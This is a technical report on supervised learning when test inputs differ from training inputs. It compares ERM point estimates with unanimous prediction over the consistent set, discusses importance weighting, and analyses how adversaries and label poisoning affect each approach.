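# Point estimates and sets of consistent hypotheses when test inputs differ from training inputs

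## Learning from examples when the test inputs may differ

In supervised learning, a program receives training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs, and must then produce outputs for new inputs. Spam filters work this way, and so do systems that read chest X-rays or turn typed questions into database queries. Most of the mathematical theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. In practice they often come from a different source, and the training examples may then not determine the right output. The program can choose one rule that did well on the examples and apply it everywhere, or it can keep every rule that fits the examples and answer only where all of those rules agree.

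Two toy problems are enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### A cut-off on the unit interval

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Inputs at or above an unknown cut-off have label 1, and inputs below it have label 0. The learner sees two examples, 0.2 with label 0 and 0.7 with label 1.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of input-to-output rules that the learner considers. Here it contains one rule for each possible cut-off. The class must be restricted in some way, because a learner that considered every possible rule could infer nothing from these two examples about any third input.

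A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is. With two labels, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A cut-off at 0.1 gives both inputs the label 1, which is wrong for 0.2 and right for 0.7, so its average loss on the training examples is 1/2. A cut-off at 0.4 labels both correctly, so its average loss is 0. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the training examples. A learner's *point estimate* is the single hypothesis it selects, by ERM or in some other way. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defines ERM so that it may return any hypothesis that reaches the minimum. Here, cut-offs at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.65 all reach it, so ERM may return any of them.

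Every cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.7 fits both examples. These cut-offs form the *consistent set*, which contains all hypotheses in the class that fit every training example. Much of the literature uses the term "version space" instead, which goes back to Mitchell's 1977 work. The *disagreement region*, which *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines formally, contains the inputs on which at least two hypotheses in the consistent set give different outputs. Input 0.5 is in this region because a cut-off at 0.4 gives it label 1 and a cut-off at 0.6 gives it label 0. The region contains every input strictly between 0.2 and 0.7. Any input outside that gap gets the same label from all consistent cut-offs. For example, they all give 0.1 the label 0 and 0.9 the label 1.

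The standard measure of a class's richness is its *VC dimension*, written d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) describes it as a measure of "expressiveness". Cut-offs have d = 1, because a single input can receive either label, but no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. Intervals on the line, where an input has label 1 if it falls between two unknown end points, have d = 2. Straight lines that divide a plane have d = 3.

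*A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) lists two assumptions behind the basic form of learning theory. The first is that the data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. The second is *realizability*, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the true rule and the labels are correct. A learner cannot always tell from the data when realizability fails. For example, if only inputs between 0.6 and 0.8 have label 1, no cut-off describes the true rule, but the cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.7 still fit both training examples.

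### Two words that always appear together

Outputs can be more complex than a yes or no. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) studies a program that translates phrases into the symbols of a formal query language. The program treats a phrase as a *bag* of words, ignoring their order but counting repetitions. Each word contributes zero or more symbols, and the output is everything the words contribute. Learning what each word contributes is difficult because a training example pairs a whole phrase with a whole output, without showing which symbols came from which word.

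The smallest version of the difficulty has two words, a and b, and one output symbol, t. A hypothesis assigns to each word a whole number of copies of t, zero or more. In training, a and b always appear together, and the bag {a, b} always maps to two copies of t. Three hypotheses fit:

| Hypothesis | {a, b} | {a} | {a, a, b} | {a, a, b, b} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a gives 2, b gives 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
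| a gives 1, b gives 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| a gives 0, b gives 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Any bag with unequal numbers of a and b, such as {a}, is in the disagreement region. The bag {a, a, b, b} is outside it, even though it never occurred in training.

More data does not necessarily help. In the cut-off problem, another example at 0.5 would rule out some of the remaining cut-offs, whichever label it had. Here, a thousand more examples of {a, b} would rule out none of the three hypotheses, because all three already fit them.

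Khani and colleagues' running example has the same form, with real words. Its phrases are "area of Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "cities in Iowa". Comparing the phrases shows what "Iowa" and "Ohio" mean, but "area" always occurs with "of", and "cities" always occurs with "in". Either word in each pair could contribute the symbol, so exactly four mappings are consistent with the examples.

### Inputs from a different source

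The training inputs come from the *training distribution* P, and the new inputs come from the *test distribution* Q. *Covariate shift* means that Q differs from P while the correct output for each input stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira's work of 2000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested only on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the cartoons look very different from the training photographs.

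Sometimes people cause the shift on purpose. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spammers who produce endless variations of explicit images to get past a detector. This still fits the definition as long as whether an image counts as explicit depends only on the image. If the law changed between training and use, the correct outputs would change too, which is a different problem.

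Their other example is a system that learned to recognise abnormal lung scans from images taken before 2019. Its training data included no cases of COVID-19, so it may miss the abnormalities that the disease causes.

In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021), Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues at Google Health trained a system to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, using 250,066 images collected from hospitals in five Indian cities up to January 2018. They then applied it to 1,819 and 605 X-rays from two Chicago hospitals, all of patients who came in during March 2020. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 on fresh images from the Indian hospitals. In Chicago, where the correct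 answer was the patient's COVID test result, it was 0.68 at one hospital and 0.65 at the other.

Most of the drop came from scoring the system on a different task from the one it had learned, although it looks like a failure under covariate shift. The system had learned to detect any abnormality, while the COVID figures measure how well it detects COVID. About a quarter of the COVID-negative X-rays at one hospital, and nearly a third at the other, showed some other abnormality, so the system was right to flag them, but those flags counted as errors. Many COVID patients also have normal X-rays. When Nabulsi and colleagues scored the same Chicago images on whether they showed any abnormality, the AUC was 0.86 at both hospitals, close to its value in India. The system also did well on tuberculosis, which the team had excluded from the training set as far as the records allowed.

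This evidence suggests that the feared failure can happen but does not always. A system with a broad enough training set can work on a disease that was not in that set. But nobody could have known from the training data alone that it would. The team found out by collecting X-rays from Chicago and comparing the system's answers with the correct ones.

A classifier's performance can also fall when the test images show no new disease. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), chest X-ray classifiers trained on images from one scanner did substantially worse on images from a Philips scanner.

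In both toy problems, the test inputs can differ from the training inputs. In the cut-off problem, training inputs might lie mostly near 0 and 1, while test inputs lie mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. In the phrase problem, training phrases might always contain a and b together, and then a user types a alone. There is a true cut-off and a true number of copies for a, but the training examples do not determine either. What should the learner output for input 0.5, or for the word a?

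### Abstaining, and the two meanings of "coverage"

A learner can also *abstain*, which means returning "don't know" instead of an output. Researchers have studied this option since Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Abstaining is most clearly useful when errors are harmful. Khani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many painkillers to take, for whom "don't know" is a better reply than a wrong number. One policy, the *unanimity rule*, is to answer only if every hypothesis in the consistent set gives the same output. This rule would abstain on 0.5 and on a alone.

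A learner that may abstain needs two scores. *Precision* is the share of its given answers that are correct. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which it answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses "coverage" in this sense. Either score means little without the other, since a learner can avoid all errors by never answering.

Error rates from different papers may not be comparable, because authors divide by different totals. Suppose a learner receives 100 inputs, answers 10 and gets 1 wrong. Its coverage is 10% and its precision is 90%. El-Yaniv and Wiener divide the errors by the number of answers, which gives an error rate of 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues divide by the number of inputs, including those on which the learner abstains, which gives 1%.

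Coverage also depends on the distribution of test inputs. If they spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, a learner using the unanimity rule answers half of them in the cut-off problem, since the disputed gap has length 0.5. If they all fall between 0.3 and 0.6, it answers none. Abstaining on those inputs is hard to count as a fault, because the training examples don't determine their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore track separately the cases where the learner abstains on an input that did come from the training distribution. They call these false rejections, and this report calls them *false abstentions*.

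"Coverage" has a second, unrelated meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate labels for each input instead of a single label. There, it means the probability that the set includes the true label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a guarantee that this probability, averaged over test inputs, is at least 1 − α, where α is an error level the user picks. Coverage can be high in one sense and low in the other. For input 0.5, the set {0, 1} is certain to include the true label, so it has perfect coverage in the conformal sense, but it amounts to no answer.

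The two usages now appear side by side. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) works within the conformal framework but uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that the model accepts. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) refers to "coverage guarantees" for prediction sets and also to an error rate on "the covered set", meaning the inputs that received an answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* has a section on "selective coverage", the probability that the set includes the true label, restricted to inputs that pass some selection. From here on, coverage means the share of inputs on which the learner answers, and *containment* means the conformal quantity.

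## Why minimising average loss gives one answer that relies on i.i.d. data

A learner that uses ERM applies its one chosen hypothesis to every input, so it has an output for input 0.5 and for the word "a". The reason to trust those outputs is a theorem that a hypothesis with a high error rate is unlikely to fit many random examples. The four-step proof shows where the theorem depends on the test inputs coming from the same source as the training inputs.

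### The bound and its proof

Suppose the hypothesis class H contains a finite number |H| of hypotheses, one of which is the true rule. The learner gets n training examples, whose inputs are i.i.d. draws from P. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from P. The true rule fits all n examples, so the lowest possible average loss is 0, and ERM returns a hypothesis that achieves it. However, this hypothesis may have a high error and fit the examples only by luck.

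Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above some small number ε.

1. A bad hypothesis gives the right label to any one training input with probability at most 1 − ε. This step uses *identical distribution*: every training input comes from P, and P also defines the error.
2. It gives the right label to all n training inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. This step uses *independence*, without which multiplying the probabilities would be invalid.
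3. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis fits everything is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*, and it needs no assumption about the data.
4. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the sum is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

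So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the training examples has an error of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. *PAC Learning and ERM* (Kandasamy, Thampakkul and Pence, 2024), a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, derives the result this way. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about (6.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or 1%. With a million hypotheses, it would be only about 1.7%, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

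Without independence, the bound can fail badly. Suppose the training set is a single draw from P, copied 1,000 times. A hypothesis with 1% error fits all the copies with probability 0.99, but would fit 1,000 independent examples with probability about 0.00004.

The assumption of identical distribution is needed to apply the theorem as well as to prove it. The theorem bounds the error under P, which is informative about test inputs only if they also come from P. Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, notes that the theorem holds for any P. This is possible because the training inputs and the inputs that define the error share one distribution.

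### What the point estimate does well

The bound covers every consistent hypothesis at once, so if test inputs come from P, whichever one ERM returns has low error with high probability.

Similar bounds hold for infinite classes, with the VC dimension d in place of ln|H|. Kalai and Kanade (2021) state in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that any hypothesis in the class that agrees with n correctly labelled examples has an error of order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The order is 1/√n if no hypothesis in the class is perfect.

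A bound of order d/n shrinks quickly as n grows. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues allows any test distribution by abstaining on some inputs, but its bound is of order √(d/n), and they prove that for some classes no method can do better under their kind of guarantee. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples, d/n is 0.0001 and √(d/n) is 0.01. A user who knows that the test inputs come from P would therefore get a much weaker guarantee by guarding against every other distribution.

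The point estimate also has full coverage, since it never abstains. Using it takes little compute, because the learner stores one hypothesis and evaluates it once per input. Finding that hypothesis may take a lot of compute, though. Kalai and Kanade point out that exact ERM is NP-hard even for some simple classes, so no known algorithm solves it quickly on every data set. In practice people run standard training software and accept whatever low-loss hypothesis it finds.

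### When test inputs come from another distribution

The bound limits the probability under P of the inputs a hypothesis gets wrong, but not where those inputs are. In the cut-off problem, suppose 1,000 training inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The two examples nearest the true cut-off, one on each side, are then about 0.002 apart on average. ERM returns a cut-off between them, so its hypothesis typically errs on at most 0.2% of inputs drawn from P. But if all the test inputs fall between the true cut-off and the chosen one, the same hypothesis gets them all wrong.

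How much the error can rise depends on how far Q is from P, usually measured by the *total variation distance*. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Under covariate shift, the error under Q is at most the error under P plus this distance. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits the bound to *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010).

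Goldwasser and colleagues prove the same inequality for abstention rates, and their argument also works for errors. One can sample from Q by drawing an input from P and, with probability equal to the total variation distance, replacing it with a different input. The hypothesis can err on the final input only if it errs on the original or the input was replaced. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives the bound.

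If the error under P is 1% and the distance is 0.1, the error under Q can be as high as 11%. An adversary can nearly reach that by finding one input that the hypothesis gets wrong and sending a stream in which 90% of the inputs are ordinary draws from P and 10% are copies of the bad one. The error is then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. If the adversary sends only copies, the error is 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this attack works on any classifier with a single error that the adversary can find, even if the true rule is in the class. More training data makes bad inputs rarer under P, but it doesn't prevent the attack if the adversary can still find one.

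The total variation bound is often far too pessimistic for shifts that nobody designed. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, adds that total variation distance tends to be large and is hard to estimate from finite samples. The survey also describes a finer measure, which is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. This measure ignores differences between P and Q that don't change how often any pair disagrees.

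In the two-word problem, suppose every training input is {a, b} and every test input is {a, a, b, b}. The total variation distance is 1, so the first bound is useless. But two mappings disagree on {a, a, b, b} exactly when they disagree on {a, b}, so the finer distance is 0, and any mapping that is correct in training is also correct in testing. Now suppose every test input is {a} instead. The mappings "a gives 2, b gives 0" and "a gives 0, b gives 2" always agree under P but always disagree under Q, so the finer distance is 1 and no bound of this kind is useful.

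The point estimate is also safe if Q never makes any input more than k times as likely as P does, because its error under Q is then at most k times its error under P. For k = 5, an error of 1% under P means an error of at most 5% under Q. Kalai and Kanade say that abstaining is unnecessary under this assumption, which is common in the literature. They are concerned with "blind spots", which are inputs that have positive probability under Q and zero probability under P. If there are any, no finite k satisfies the assumption.

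### Reweighting the training examples

If the learner knows how Q differs from P, it can try to correct for the difference. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training input x by Q(x)/P(x), so that inputs more common in testing than in training count for more. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the method to Shimodaira's 2000 paper and describes it as widely adopted. The method works because the average weighted loss under P is the sum over inputs of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) × loss, and P(x) cancels, which leaves the average loss under Q.

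Suppose 90% of the cat-and-dog classifier's training images are photographs and 10% are cartoons, while the test images are split evenly between the two. The weights are then 5/9 for a photograph and 5 for a cartoon. A hypothesis that errs on 2% of photographs and 30% of cartoons has an error of 4.8% under P. Its weighted error is 0.9 × 5/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 16%, which equals its error under Q.

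If the training set contains only photographs, the method fails because the weight for a cartoon would require dividing by zero, and the training set has no cartoons to apply it to. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the condition that P must give positive probability to every input that has positive probability under Q. Under that condition, minimising the weighted loss also minimises the test loss as the number of examples grows without limit.

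Very unequal weights also cause problems when the number of examples is finite. If cartoons made up 0.1% of training images and half of test images, each cartoon would have a weight of 500. A training set of 1,000 images would contain about one cartoon, and that image would carry half of the total weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) give simple cases where importance weighting fails, and prove learning guarantees that require the average squared weight to be finite. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction* says that real problems often violate this requirement. The learner must also estimate the weights, usually from a sample of unlabelled test inputs.

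Even perfect weights cannot break a tie between hypotheses that fit every training example. Each of these hypotheses has a loss of 0 on every example, so its weighted average loss is 0 whatever the weights are.

Large neural networks can often fit all their training data, so this matters in practice. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks of several designs with different importance weights. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect shrank as training continued, provided the network could separate the classes. Two common training techniques, a penalty on large parameters and batch normalisation, restored part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton still saw a problem, because nobody knows how large a penalty would produce the correct weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in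 Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, found that the effect faded in the same way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

Theory for simpler models fits these findings. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Training converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples, and the weights affect how fast it gets there. In the cut-off problem, with examples at 0.2 and 0.7, the largest-margin cut-off is 0.45 however heavily one weights either example.

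### Whether matching P to Q is always best

Importance weighting tries to make the training data stand in for data from Q, but even real data from Q is not always the best training data. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves this in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* for *efficient* learners, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier work had shown that a mismatch can help a particular learning method, but that method might have been a poor choice for the matched data. Pérez-Guijarro avoids this problem by allowing the best efficient learner for each training distribution. The proof assumes that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. Most cryptographers believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.

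In outline, the construction uses strings of n bits as inputs and a secret n-bit key that determines the true rule. To any efficient learner that doesn't know the key, the labels of random inputs look like coin flips. Pérez-Guijarro then changes the rule on n special inputs so that their labels, in order, are the bits of the key. Test inputs are uniformly random. If training inputs are too, the learner will almost certainly never see a special one, since for n = 100 the chance per example is about 8 in 10^29. If the training inputs are all special ones, several hundred examples are enough for the learner to read off the whole key and compute every label.

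With unlimited computing time, ERM would learn well from the matched data. There are at most 2^100 rules, so ln|H| is about 69, and the bound from the start of this section limits the error to 1% after about 7,200 examples. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the rule that fits those examples. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the results depend on the restriction to efficient learners and that the example relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest. Whether natural problems behave this way is an open question. The result doesn't show that an accidental mismatch between training and test data would help, because someone who knew the rule designed the mismatch here.

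### How least squares breaks a tie

ERM may return any of the hypotheses that tie for the lowest loss. In practice, the choice depends on some detail of the algorithm, such as the starting point of a search, and the user gets no notice of the tie.

The two-word problem is a small example of this, in which a contributes m_a copies of t and b contributes m_b. Every training example is {a, b} with two copies of t, so the squared loss on each is (m_a + m_b − 2)². Khani and colleagues compare their method with a point estimate of this type. It minimises the squared loss over real numbers, and the program rounds only its output to whole numbers.

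Every pair of numbers that sums to 2 has a loss of 0. The standard least squares formula, which uses a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse, returns the pair with the smallest *norm*, meaning the smallest sum of squares. The sum of squares is 4 for "2 and 0" and 2 for "1 and 1". Since 2 is the smallest possible for a pair that sums to 2, the point estimate is "1 and 1".

The least-squares solution is perfect on {a, b}. For the word a alone it outputs 1, which is wrong if a actually contributes 2 and b contributes 0. The even split came from the formula, not from the training data. It would be a reasonable guess for two words that play similar roles, but a poor one for "cities in", where most of the meaning is in the first word. A single training example with a on its own would remove the tie, and least squares would then find the true values.

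Khani and colleagues write that the point estimate, by minimising average loss, "implicitly assumes i.i.d. examples". One can run the calculation on any list of examples, and the assumption enters only when someone uses the result on new inputs because its average loss was low. If the new inputs are all {a, b}, this reasoning is sound, and it would have been equally sound for "2 and 0", so the tie is harmless under the i.i.d. assumption.

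### Why a confidence cut-off misses the error

An obvious fix is to keep the point estimate but let the learner abstain when the prediction is too uncertain. The classic version, *Chow's rule*, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller fixed loss α to abstaining. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the learner should answer when 1 − p is at most α and abstain otherwise. With α = 0.1, it answers when p is at least 0.9.

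This rule is optimal if p is the true probability of the label given the input, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) defines it using those true probabilities. A learner doesn't have them, so it must use estimates that it fitted to examples from P and that may be badly wrong elsewhere.

In the cut-off problem each input has exactly one correct label, so the true probability that 0.5 has label 1 is either 0 or 1, and Chow's rule with the true probabilities would never abstain. The learner doesn't know which cut-off is the true one, and a single chosen cut-off contains no information about that uncertainty. A cut-off at 0.45, for example, gives label 1 to both 0.5 and 0.9 without distinguishing between them. Some classifiers output a graded score, which engineers can *calibrate* so that answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time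 on a sample. Khani and colleagues object that such methods do not guarantee precision for every training set and test input.

Khani and colleagues measure confidence in their least-squares estimate with a rounding tolerance. The estimate can produce fractions, but a correct output contains only whole numbers. If every number in the output is within the tolerance of a whole number, the program rounds the numbers and answers. Otherwise it returns "don't know".

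This sometimes works. If we change the two-word problem so that {a, b} maps to one copy of t, the smallest-norm solution is 1/2 for each word, and the output for a alone is 0.5. The program correctly abstains at any tolerance below 0.5, since a might contribute 0 or 1.

With two copies of t, the output for a alone is exactly 1, which passes the test even with a tolerance of zero. "1 and 1" gives a whole number for every bag of a's and b's, so the program would never abstain on these bags at any tolerance. Khani and colleagues observed this kind of failure on artificial data, where the point estimate could fall short of 100% precision at every tolerance they tried.

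The distance to the nearest whole number describes the output of a single hypothesis. It doesn't show whether the training examples determine that output. Checking this requires a comparison with at least one other hypothesis that fits the same examples. For instance, "a gives 2, b gives 0" also fits them, and it outputs 2 for the word a.

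## Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees

Let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the training examples, and let C be the consistent set, which contains every hypothesis h in the class with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. For a new input x, let C(x) be the set of outputs that the hypotheses in C give for x. This set is already a kind of prediction, since it lists every output still possible given the examples. The unanimity rule answers if C(x) has exactly one member, and abstains otherwise.

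In the cut-off problem with examples at 0.2 and 0.7, C(0.1) = {0} and C(0.5) = {0, 1}, so the rule outputs 0 for 0.1 and abstains on 0.5. In the two-word problem, C({a}) = {0, 1, 2}, so the rule abstains on a alone, where least squares gave the output 1. The bag {a, a, b, b} is two copies of the training bag, so C({a, a, b, b}) = {4} and the rule outputs 4, even though the learner has never seen this bag.

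The running example of Khani and colleagues shows the same contrast with real words. All four mappings that fit "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa" give the same output for the new phrase "area of Ohio". They give four different outputs for "area in Ohio", because this phrase splits up the pairs "area of" and "cities in". Both phrases combine familiar words in a new way, but the rule answers the first and abstains on the second, since it considers only whether the mappings agree and not whether the input looks unusual.

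### Why the answers are correct and why no safe rule gives more of them

Under realizability, the true rule fits every training example and so belongs to C. Its output for any input x is therefore in C(x). If C(x) has only one member, that member is the correct output.

A learner also cannot answer more inputs without risking an error. Suppose it answers y on an input x for which C(x) has at least two members. Then some hypothesis g in C gives x a different output. If g were the true rule, the training labels would be the same, because g fits all of them, so the learner would still answer y and would be wrong. For example, if a learner trained on the two examples at 0.2 and 0.7 gives 0.5 the label 1, it is wrong when the true cut-off is 0.6.

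El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for test inputs drawn from the same distribution as training inputs. In that setting, a learner that answers on 0.5 could still have zero error if 0.5 never occurs, so they construct a distribution that could have produced the training set but also sometimes produces the disputed input. In the cut-off problem, this distribution could give probability 0.45 to each of 0.2 and 0.7, and 0.1 to 0.5. Two draws then give 0.2 followed by 0.7 with probability of about 0.2, and when that happens the learner makes errors on 10% of inputs, so zero error is not guaranteed. Tossing a coin to decide whether to answer does not help, since the learner would still be wrong some of the time.

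The rule is optimal only for a given hypothesis class. If the learner also knew that the cut-off was a multiple of 0.25, only 0.25 and 0.5 would fit the examples, and it could safely give 0.6 the label 1. With no restriction on the class, it could label only the inputs it saw in training. Confidence in the guarantee therefore depends on how good the reasons are for believing the restriction.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe the unanimity rule as a pair of any one hypothesis from C and a function that decides when to use it. Where the rule answers, it agrees with ERM, because every consistent hypothesis gives that answer. The only difference is that ERM also answers everywhere else. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the common heuristic of putting a threshold on a confidence score does not give the best function for deciding when to answer.

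Neither the proof of correctness nor the basic argument for optimality uses a distribution over inputs. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, stress that the guarantee holds even if P and Q have no inputs in common. In their example, the training inputs lie in one ball, the test inputs in another that does not touch it, and a flat boundary separates the two labels. Both the total variation distance and the finer measure based on pairs of hypotheses are then 1, so the error bounds for a point estimate are useless. If all the boundaries that fit the training examples put a test input on the same side, its label is still certain, and the test distribution affects only how often this happens.

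### What three adversaries can do

An adversary might control the test inputs, the selection of training inputs or the training labels.

| The adversary | Point estimate | Unanimity rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chooses the test inputs | If it is wrong on any input, it can be wrong every time | Makes no errors, but coverage can fall to zero |
| chooses which correctly labelled training inputs the learner sees | Can be wrong on a large share of ordinary test inputs | Makes no errors, but coverage can fall to almost zero |
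| alters training labels | Can be wrong on a large share of ordinary test inputs | Can give wrong answers, unless the method allows for altered labels |

Khani and colleagues write that an adversary who controls the inputs "can only hurt the recall" of unanimous prediction. Recall here means the share of test inputs answered correctly, which equals coverage when every answer is correct.

Suppose the true cut-off is 0.6 and ERM has returned 0.45, both of which fit the examples at 0.2 and 0.7. If an adversary sends only inputs between 0.45 and 0.6, the point estimate is wrong every time. The unanimity rule abstains on every input strictly between 0.2 and 0.7, so it makes no errors on the adversary's inputs and answers none of them. This stops an adversary who wants wrong answers, but not one who only wants to put the system out of use.

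A point estimate can keep giving wrong answers even when the learner is told the correct label after each attempt. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, note that ERM can make infinitely many mistakes on a sequence of adversarial inputs, even for a class with d = 1 and with every label correct. Cut-offs are such a class. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.7 and the learner always picks the midpoint between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1. The adversary always sends the learner's current cut-off. The first input is 0.45, which the learner labels 1, but the correct label is 0. The midpoint moves to 0.575, so the adversary sends that next, then 0.6375, and so on. Each correction narrows the gap, but the midpoint never reaches 0.7 and every answer is wrong. The unanimity rule would abstain on each of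 these inputs.

Other adversaries start with an ordinary input and alter it, as a spammer might alter an image to get it past a filter. The unanimity rule works without any change, however large the alteration, if the correct answer is defined as the true label of the altered input. But the rule can fail if the correct answer is the true label of the original. For example, if the true cut-off is 0.69 and the adversary moves an input from 0.65 to 0.75, the rule labels it 1, which is correct for 0.75 but not for 0.65.

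Balcan and colleagues handle this by attaching a radius to each answer. The radius is the distance from the input to the nearest place where the consistent hypotheses disagree or agree on a different label. For the input 0.75 it is 0.05, because the disputed gap ends at 0.7. The answer is correct for the original input as long as the adversary moved it by less than 0.05. They prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can give a larger radius for any input. They contrast the guarantee with *certified robustness*, which means only that small changes to the input will not change the output, so a classifier that always returns 1 has certified robustness even if it is wrong half the time.

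Now suppose the adversary chooses the training inputs, the true cut-off is 0.6, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The adversary shows the learner only inputs from 0.9 upwards, all correctly labelled 1. Every cut-off from 0 to 0.9 fits these examples. ERM may return 0.1 and mislabel every input between 0.1 and 0.6, which is half of the test inputs. The unanimity rule answers only from 0.9 upwards, so its coverage is 10%, and all its answers are correct.

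The adversary in this example did damage by withholding examples, but adding correctly labelled ones cannot make the unanimity rule worse. Each new example may remove hypotheses from C but never the true rule, so the learner can still answer every input it could answer before. The disagreement region can therefore only shrink as examples accumulate, and Hanneke (2015) uses this property in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* to prove tighter bounds on the region's size.

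A point estimate can get worse when someone adds a correctly labeled example. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.45 and the learner again picks the midpoint. With examples at 0.2 and 0.7, the midpoint is 0.45, the correct cut-off. If the adversary then adds an example at 0.4 with its correct label, 0, the midpoint moves to 0.55 and the learner is wrong about every input from 0.45 up to 0.55. The same example helps the unanimity rule, which can now answer inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Goel and colleagues describe research on such attacks as work on *clean-label poisoning*.

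The proof of correctness requires the true rule to be in C, and one wrong label can remove it. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.6, so the training inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 should have labels 0, 0 and 1. If the adversary changes the label of 0.5 to 1, every cut-off above 0.2 and up to 0.5 fits the data. These cut-offs all give 0.55 the label 1, which is wrong. The learner has no sign of the error, because many hypotheses fit the data and they all agree on this input.

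If the adversary had changed the label of 0.2 instead, no cut-off would fit and C would be empty. The hypotheses in an empty set trivially agree on every input, so the definition requires C(x) to contain exactly one output. When C is empty, C(x) is empty too, and the rule abstains on every input. The learner also finds out that something is wrong, but not which label was changed.

Khani and colleagues restore the guarantee by keeping every mapping that would fit after at most a fixed number of changes to the training outputs. When the adversary has changed the label of 0.5, allowing one wrong label brings back every cut-off up to 0.7, including the true one. The rule then answers only from 0.7 upwards, and its answers are correct. This method lowers coverage and requires a known limit on the number of altered labels.

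### From version spaces to reliable learning

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed representing all the rules consistent with the training data and eliminating any that new examples contradict. He discussed the method in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy, the study of molecules through their spectra.

Eleven years later, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used such sets to build programs that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm *reliable* if every "yes" or "no" its program outputs is correct. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require the program to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability over the training examples, it answers "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs from the training distribution.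 Only usefulness depends on that distribution, since reliability covers every possible input.

They wanted to find a way to teach a program a complicated yes-or-no rule built from many simple "and" and "or" steps. Learning such a rule directly from examples is probably infeasible, so a teacher supplies a separate lesson for each step. Their example is a simplified version of the US tax definition of a dependent. One lesson teaches "my child or my parent", another teaches "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine the results.

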